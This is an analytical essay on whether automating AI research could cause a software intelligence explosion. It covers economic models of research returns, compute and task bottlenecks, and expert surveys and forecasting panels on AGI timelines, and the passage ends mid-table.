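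Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can now run two AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers the second doubling takes.

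| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed if each doubling takes three times as many | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed if each doubling takes one and a half times as many | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. In the first, progress slows down even though no work has to wait for a human. In the second, it speeds up, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Progress would hold a steady pace if each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

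### The equation

Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed to describe innovation in general:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of the software, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labour. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they are only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

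With human researchers, *E* depends on how many people a company hires. After full automation, *E* is proportional to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are above 1.

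Making *E* proportional to *A* is reasonable when an improvement makes AI cheaper to run, but less obviously so when it makes AI more capable. Chan and colleagues assume that a gain in capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, an assumption they admit is questionable.

Their central figures are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the estimated current doubling time for training efficiency. The table compares their case with one in which λ is 0.2 smaller than β, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

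| | λ − β = 0.39 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.2 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 5.9 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 7.8 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | 75 months |
| Pace after nine doublings | More than 10 times the starting pace | Less than a third of the starting pace |

Fairly small changes in two numbers that nobody can measure well can change the forecast from a tenfold acceleration within a year and a half to a slowdown lasting years. In the accelerating case, the software has to become several hundred times as efficient, which takes nine doublings, before progress is ten times as fast. That may be possible, since Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could rise by a factor of between a million and ten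 thousand trillion before reaching its limits, though this range is a guess. The equation reaches infinity less than two months after the nine doublings, so it must stop describing reality at some point.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress more than two and a half times as fast. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17, so the odd value affects the date more than the conclusion.

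The starting speed also matters. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, but full automation could itself make research suddenly faster. They estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a day of expert research takes about 500,000 tokens. That is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But the first AI systems to match experts might need far more computation. Forethought notes that if they need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people.

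If the jump did happen, progress could be very fast even with *r* below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which software doubles within a month of full automation and *r* is 0.7. Because *r* is below 1, progress slows over time, with each doubling taking 35% longer than the last, but the software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI automates anything, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human research effort behind it has grown. Chan and colleagues take their figures from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 essay by Ho and Whitfill published by Epoch AI. The essay estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals,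 ranges that should each contain the true value with 90% probability, were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so the first two include values below 1.

Eth and Davidson had relied on earlier Epoch estimates with a similar spread. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for chess programs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle.

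All of these estimates could be too high because companies were buying much more compute in the years the data cover. The transformer, for example, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Some of the apparent improvement in software may therefore have depended on having more chips. This is the most serious problem with the data, because the equation is supposed to describe what would happen if compute stayed the same.

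The estimates may also be too low. Most cover only the initial training of a model and leave out gains from further training and better tools. They treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, gains in capability are worth more than the equation implies.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, so their estimate of *r* could be too high or too low. If the number of contributors they missed grew faster than the number they counted, research effort grew faster than the count suggests, and the true *r* is lower than their estimate. If it grew more slowly, the true *r* is higher. Economists have also tested these equations mainly on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, so we don't know whether they still work when software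 improves several-fold in a year.

The data are weak evidence that *r* is above 1. Ho and Whitfill say the debate rests on evidence "shakier than most people realize".

### Compute for experiments

The equation also leaves out the compute that researchers need to test their ideas. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people used before may spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

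How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds to such a change by using much more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress from accelerating.

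Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. When they counted total compute, σ was 2.58, so an explosion would be possible if *r* is above 1. But frontier models were growing over the same period, and researchers may need experiments that grow with them. When they counted how many near-frontier-size experiments a company could run, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

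Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute. This especially weakens the second version, because it implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

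People who think an explosion is possible reply that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. Researchers already use small training runs to predict the results of much larger ones, and automated researchers might do this better. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. But the same software lets developers build larger or more capable frontier models, so the experiments may have to grow too, which would offset some of the savings.

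A shortage of compute may also limit progress only after a large acceleration. In one example from *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson assumes that thinking and compute are moderately poor substitutes, with a σ of about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. That limit is still three times the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues consider.

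In practice, the amount of compute would not stay fixed either. AI companies could use revenue from better models to buy more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a second feedback loop. This loop is slower than the software loop because chips and data centres take time to build, but it would relieve the compute shortage over a few years.

### Tasks that resist automation

If AI can do nine tenths of the research work and people have to do the rest, people will slow the whole process down. How much they slow it depends on whether extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another.

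Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the usual equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one great researcher. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Gains in capability let AI do more kinds of tasks, while gains in efficiency let the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do.

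An explosion in his model requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes almost unlimited on the tasks AI can do, but the tasks left to humans limit total output. Under his assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour would raise research output about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about sixtyfold if it could do 80%. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips is spread over more and more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

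Tadepalli then estimated a version of *r* for each kind of progress. For capability, which he calculated mainly from METR's time horizons, he got 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency he got 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both have to exceed 1, which they did in 49% of his simulations.

That 49% is an unreliable estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which could make the true chance lower, and Tadepalli himself puts little weight on the exact figure. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency is growing differ by a factor of ten.

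His results also weaken the argument that a few hard-to-automate tasks would rule out an explosion. In his model, AI never automates every task, but progress can still accelerate if the human share of the work shrinks fast enough. But he assumes that this share will keep shrinking in a regular way. If AI takes over 95% of the tasks and then gets stuck on choosing which problems to pursue, as the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did, the model no longer applies.

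Cunningham and colleagues describe another way progress could speed up and then stall. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute used by that process to zero, the total only halves. For several months, this could look like the beginning of an explosion to people inside the company. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably be better at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, than at inventing new model designs.

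### The time between generations

Adding researchers does not by itself shorten a three-month training run. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, nearly four of the nine doublings happen in the last three months. A company that had to train each new model from scratch would need to get those last doublings from a single model, roughly 14 times as efficient as the one before.

An AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. The usual equation leaves out this delay, because it treats improvement as continuous, with each small advance immediately helping to produce the next. Ord shows that if the generation time can never fall below some minimum, even a minute, there can be only finitely many generations by any given date, so progress cannot become infinite, however large the step from one generation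 to the next.

Whether progress reaches infinity by a fixed date depends on how quickly the generations shorten. If each generation takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a finite time, as in Solomonoff's model. But if successive generations take one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no such date.

Ord thinks a plausible path for AI progress has three phases. Progress first speeds up as AI replaces slow human work and the time between AI generations falls. Once that time reaches its minimum, progress continues at a fast but steady exponential rate. It finally levels off as the software approaches some limit.

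Companies can shorten the cycle by training an existing model further instead of starting again, or by training more efficiently, so that a model reaches a given level in less time. Rewriting the software around a model, such as the tools it uses, can take seconds. Ord doubts that the fastest of these methods would go far alone, because each changes only a small part of the system. Chan and colleagues also say it is unclear how far such workarounds can go.

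Ord doesn't find this reassuring. Even if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, people would have to deal with a decade's worth of progress every year.

### Data and Chollet's objection

The expected shortage of internet text could also slow the loop, and people may be unable to provide useful examples for systems better than themselves. In some fields, AI systems can avoid these limits by practising on problems that a computer can check. AI research suits this approach fairly well, because an agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the result improved, whereas a system learning about a new drug has to wait for laboratory results or a clinical trial.

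Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow kind, so AI could become extremely good at making AI more efficient while improving much more slowly at medicine or management.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC series of benchmarks, made a more general version of this objection in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends not only on the brain but also on a body, an environment, and the tools and knowledge other people have accumulated. A child with an exceptional brain who grew up without human contact would not become a great scientist. So if only the brain improved, the environment would soon become the limit. Chollet also pointed out that science already improves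 itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet he thought it was advancing at a roughly steady rate, despite an enormous increase in the number of scientists.

The history of science is good evidence that discoveries get harder to make, but the equation already accounts for this through β. Automated AI research would also have a feedback loop that science has lacked, in which a discovery can quickly increase the number of researchers. Software that is twice as efficient could double the number of automated researchers within days.

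His point about the environment is stronger, though it applies less to AI research than to most other work. An AI system inside an AI company has a suitable environment for learning AI research in the company's code, chips and results from thousands of past experiments, but it has no hospital or government in which to learn other kinds of work. Ord similarly notes that even unlimited compute might not make today's systems good at work with no clear way to score the result. If Chollet is right, an explosion in AI research might produce systems that are superhuman programmers but still have to learn most other jobs slowly, by doing them.

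### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

AI already helps to improve AI, but researchers disagree about whether it now helps enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and have roughly calculated how close it is.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software raises the index by about 4.5 points. They also assume that research effort has to double for efficiency to double (an *r* of 1). The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points makes AI research twice as productive, or about 15% more productive per point. They estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At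 that rate, 4.5 points make research only about one and a half times as productive, so the loop would not sustain itself.

The answer depends heavily on how fast software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that its efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of a tenfold yearly improvement. If the tenfold figure is correct and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. That is below the 9% estimated, so the loop would already be strong enough. The 9% comes from people's opinions of their own productivity, which tend to be too high. But it is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising lately. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calculation "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

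Direct measurements of the pace of progress are scarce. In August 2026, Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, and in October METR estimated that the company's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. But a single increase in speed does not show that research will keep speeding up.

In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the pace of progress doubles after nine and a half months, again in just under five, and a third time in less than two and a half. METR's figure of 1.9, even if accurate, covers roughly the first doubling, and a single lasting speedup would look the same so far. If the pace at Anthropic were still about twice the old rate in late 2027, it would be hard to argue that the loop was sustaining itself. A fourfold pace by the middle of that year would be much better evidence that it was.

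Faster progress would still not prove that there is a self-sustaining loop, because the companies are also spending more. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff at the leading companies grows two- to threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Any of these changes could speed up progress without such a loop.

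Evidence about what AI adds to research is also mixed. OpenAI's agents are getting better at long research tasks, but Naam's reading of the company's data suggests that their reliability is improving only slowly. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made 82 improvements that together sped up training 33-fold, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. Each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record, and they made only small contributions. Models have improved since then, but the contest is a useful test because it measures new progress on a problem many people have already worked on.

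*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick all the apples up to a certain height. When a company first uses the robot, the harvest jumps because nobody has picked the low apples at that speed before. The harvest then falls back until someone builds a taller robot. A burst of AI-made improvements could therefore come from a single new model working through a backlog of easy ones.

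Ord argues that no measurement over a short period can settle the matter, since the loop may strengthen or weaken later. But better data could narrow the range of possible answers considerably. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model about whether an explosion occurs. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to randomly give some teams extra researchers and others extra compute, then compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they suggest first asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

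## What do surveys and forecasting panels say about the dates?

Clark, Kokotajlo and Cotra each give their own dates, which depend on quantities that nobody has measured well. Another approach is to ask many people who know the field and combine their answers. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, runs a panel that answers new questions every month, and Metaculus collects forecasts from anyone who signs up. Most questions in all three concern AGI or something like it, and only a few concern AI research.

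### Four surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys. It used NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022, then added three more conferences and a journal in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) found that researchers from the added venues had much the same opinions as the others, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the changes in the answers after 2022.

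Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. The sample size below comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey answered | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
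|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) barely changed over six years, then moved 18 years earlier over the next two and a half years. The forecast date for full automation of labour moved later by 28 years, then earlier by 66 years.

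The newest figures predate the growth in the best models' time horizons from about an hour to about a working week. A survey today might well produce an earlier date than 2042, but nobody knows how much earlier.

### The job of AI researcher, and what might follow

Before asking about full automation of labour, AI Impacts asks when machines could take over the jobs of truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. Respondents in the 2022 and 2023 surveys gave later dates for the first three than researchers had in 2016, but earlier dates for their own job, AI researcher. They still expected that milestone to be decades away, according to Grace and colleagues.

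The published researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to do some of the steps in building a model much sooner than the whole job of an AI researcher. For each of 39 tasks, the survey asked when a well-funded laboratory would need no more than a year to build an AI system that could do it. The group gave all but six tasks at least a 50% chance of reaching that point within ten years. One task was to fine-tune an open-source language model (train an existing model further) without human help, and the group gave it at least a 50% chance by 2028.

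Survey respondents also assessed an argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument was that if AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up further progress, and within five years this feedback could make technology advance more than ten times as fast. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" (41% to 60%) of being broadly correct.

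Respondents were more cautious about the event itself. If high-level machine intelligence existed, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would speed up dramatically within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. If the chance rises steadily in between, it would be between a quarter and a third after five years, well below 50%. Part of the difference may be that the argument says only that the feedback *could* have this effect. The medians for AI vastly better than people at every profession were lower, at 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

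These answers had hardly changed since 2016. Only the last median, which had been 50%, was different. The models that came out between the surveys seem to have changed researchers' minds about when machines will match people, but not about what would happen after that.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers directly about recursive self-improvement in an online poll, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26% thought that self-improving AI already existed, 21% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. With so few respondents, the 26% would have a margin of error of about eight points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random. The definition was also loose, since a system had only to contribute to a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with less human involvement.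 Someone who had watched coding agents at work could reasonably say that this had already happened, without believing that any AI system could build its successor alone.

### How AI Impacts turns thousands of answers into one date

The dates in the AI Impacts surveys are not the middle respondent's date. AI Impacts calculates them in four steps.

1. Each respondent gives three points. Half of them name the years by which they think the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half state the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 10, 20 and 50 for full automation of labour).
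2. A computer fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The curve gives that person's probability for every year, including years nobody asked about.
3. For each year, AI Impacts averages the probabilities of all respondents.
4. It reports the year in which this average reaches 50%.

In step 3, AI Impacts could use the median probability for each year instead of the average. An example with three invented respondents shows how much difference that makes.

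| Chance of the event | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| Moderate | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Sceptic | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Average of the three | 27% | 40% | 54% |
| Middle of the three | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Under both methods, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2060s. But the chance by 2035 is 27% under one method and 10% under the other, because a single confident optimist can raise an average a lot. Anyone who uses the surveys to judge whether AI might arrive soon is therefore relying on the estimates that depend most on the choice of method.

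Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, also found in the real survey answers from 2023 that using the median probability instead of the mean always lowered the chances for early dates and raised them for late ones. He preferred the median mainly because it is convenient to work with, and had very little confidence that it was an improvement.

Averaging gives especially odd results for full automation of labour. Some respondents thought it almost certain by 2100 and others almost impossible, with fewer in between. The average probability cannot reach 80% until some of the doubters' curves have risen a long way, which by the original method happens in 2843. Averaging the respondents' dates would be even worse. When AI Impacts asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation, the typical answer was 70, but the mean was about 784,000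 because a few people wrote enormous numbers.

The curve-fitting in step 2 matters much less. A gamma distribution can pass through two points but not always three, so it misrepresents some people's answers. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that passed through all three points, the group's result hardly changed.

### Why the dates are fragile

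The largest gap in the surveys is between the predicted dates for high-level machine intelligence and for full automation of labour. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they have been more than half a century apart in all four surveys.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. They point out that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents considered specific jobs and then tried to name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may well lead someone to give a later date for all jobs. AI Impacts also asked different people the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile conflicting answers.

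Adamczewski combined the answers to the two questions by taking the middle probability, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates rather than the 50% date. He also found evidence that people report the earlier, task-based dates far more often than the later dates from the other question. However, the combined dates are a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers, and they may not match what anyone would say after thinking about both questions.

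Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. In 2023, the combined answers of respondents who named years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while the answers of those who stated probabilities put that date at 2057. The published date of 2047 blends the two sets of answers. The typical respondent asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 20 years, but the typical respondent asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%. One possible reason is that people take the years in the question as a hint. Someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that 10 years is meant to be soon and give it a low probability.

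Answers differ even more between individual respondents than between the two wordings. Among those who named years for high-level machine intelligence, 15% thought it would reach a 50% chance within seven years, and another 15% thought that would take at least fifty. Among those who stated probabilities, 15% gave it a 4% chance or less within twenty years, and another 15% gave it 75% or more. Grace and colleagues' curve for the whole group has a narrow confidence interval, but this shows only that they know the average opinion quite precisely. With a large enough sample, the interval would be narrow even if no two respondents agreed.

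Most of the people AI Impacts contacts do not reply. For the fourth survey it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, or 10%, and then removed people it had invited by mistake. In 2016 about 21% replied. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That makes it less likely that, say, one region dominates the results, which matters because respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. But researchers who find the subject interesting may still reply more often than equally qualified colleagues who don't.

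The fourth survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. These employees have seen systems that other researchers haven't, though that may not mean their forecasts deserve more weight.

### Thirteen years in sixteen months

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. They had good reason to change their minds, because OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 in that time. The change is too large to be an accident of sampling. It cannot be due to wording either, because the questions were almost identical, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains. The later of the two 2023 figures was 34 years, still shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

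But the forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. The expected dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys came forward by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later. Some of this difference is to be expected, since a date 37 years away has more room to move than one five or ten years away. The change since 2016 is harder to explain, because 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts has asked about since then had later dates in the new surveys, while the date for machines that can do everything had come forward by 14 years. Respondents don't seem to work out the long-range date by adding up what AI still has to learn. They may rely more on a general impression of how fast the field is moving, and ChatGPT changed that impression.

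Grace and colleagues also tried an indirect method. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about all tasks than to the 93 years they gave for all occupations, which is some reason to trust the earlier date more. But the method assumes that the remaining distance is no harder than the part already covered.

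### The monthly panel

AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, so it cannot tell whether individuals have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they include computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology, as well as superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions. LEAP compares the experts' forecasts with those of the general public.

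Under LEAP's demanding definition of AGI, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

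The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, and 2050 is their 50% date only if it does arrive this century. Their overall 50% date is therefore later than 2050. That is surprisingly late compared with AI Impacts' 2042, because LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to meet, and its experts answered more than a year after AI Impacts' respondents, when much better models were available.

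This may be partly because LEAP's forecasters are predicting what the panel will say, and AGI could exist for years before most panellists agree that it does. Agreement might be slow, since about 22% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that AGI already existed, though the definition there was easier to meet.

This kind of question is easy to misreport. LEAP's panellists estimated that 23% of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI progress would match some of the claims of AI company leaders, as the closest to reality. LEAP's first results appeared to show that experts gave the scenario a 23% chance of being the closest, but a panellist who made that estimate might be certain that it won't be. The physicist titotal, who had criticised the AI 2027 model, helped draw attention to the mistake, and the institute corrected its wording, according to a comment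 on *Introducing LEAP*.

LEAP's question about METR's time horizons is closer to AI research. The panel predicted when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours.

| Group | Median date for eight-hour tasks | Longest 80% horizon expected by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
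| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

When the survey opened on 20 April, the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Less than three weeks later, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours, longer than any of the three groups had expected for the end of the year. Reaching eight hours takes one more doubling, and METR's doubling times are measured in months. A forecast of 2030 therefore makes sense only if progress is about to slow sharply, or if the panellists hadn't looked closely at the trend.

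The panel's experts still expect more from AI than the public does. Portfolio reports that the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%. But the median expert expects far less than the heads of the leading AI companies.

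### Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters can update their answers at any time, so the site's dates can reflect news sooner than a survey's. It has two well-known questions about AGI, each with a list of tests that one AI system must pass. The easier question, about "weakly general AI", includes a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The harder one, about the "first general AI system", adds a robotic test of assembling a model car.

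Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for AGI went from about fifty years away to about five years away in 2025, or around 2030. By early 2026, the median forecast for the harder of two Metaculus AGI questions had moved later, to about 2033. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for that question and August 2028 for the easier one.

The date moved two or three years later while METR's time horizons kept lengthening. These trends may be compatible, because the harder question requires a system to assemble a model car, which an excellent AI programmer might not be able to do. AI might therefore automate AI research well before that question resolves. The easier question could resolve before AI can automate research, because a system could pass a school exam and finish a video game without being useful in a laboratory.

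Sarma and colleagues regard the general shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, on forecasting sites and in models based on compute. But the people behind these forecasts read the same news and often each other's work. When ChatGPT or a new METR chart changes opinions everywhere at once, agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What researchers say in interviews

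Surveys show how much researchers disagree but not why. To find out why, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven were researchers at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were at universities. The rest came from other companies and non-profits.

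They broadly agreed about the first stages. Seventeen described AI tools that first speed up coding, then take over parts of projects, and eventually carry out research themselves. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of these thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas.

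The researchers disagreed about what it would take to get from today's systems to full automation. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements. University researchers were more divided, and several thought it would first require a conceptual breakthrough. One doctoral student argued that it is almost impossible to recognise a revolutionary idea in advance, so a model would have little to learn from. But a professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, which he described as an enormous search through possible training choices.

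Compute was the most commonly mentioned limit, coming up in 11 of the interviews. Sixteen interviewees expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

The two groups also work in different surroundings. Company researchers said they discuss self-improvement regularly and their leaders encourage it. One said people inside the companies had repeatedly seen the sceptics' arguments turn out false. At universities, criticism is part of the culture. One doctoral student said people who raise the subject there risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

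Working at an AI company or in academia could distort judgement. People who believe strongly in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics remember decades of broken promises and may not have used the newest systems. Their access could get worse if companies keep AI that can do AI research for internal use, as half of the twenty interviewees who gave a clear answer expected. A survey of people who publish at conferences would then miss many of the people with the best access to the evidence.

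Field and colleagues invited 182 people to get 25 interviews, ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations. They did not try to draw a representative sample, and they used Claude to classify each person's position for the comparisons between groups. The interviews are good evidence of the arguments researchers make, but not of how many researchers hold each view.

One company researcher used METR's chart to plan his own work. He assumed a doubling time of four months and guessed that the time horizon would reach 40 hours after five more doublings, in the spring of 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached about that level in September 2026.

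### Why the same evidence leads to different forecasts

In July 2025, CSET held a day-and-a-half workshop with people from AI companies, universities, government and non-profits. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off before AI matched people at everything. Participants often misunderstood each other because they had different ideas of how automation works.

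| Picture | What happens as AI takes over more of the work |
|---|---|
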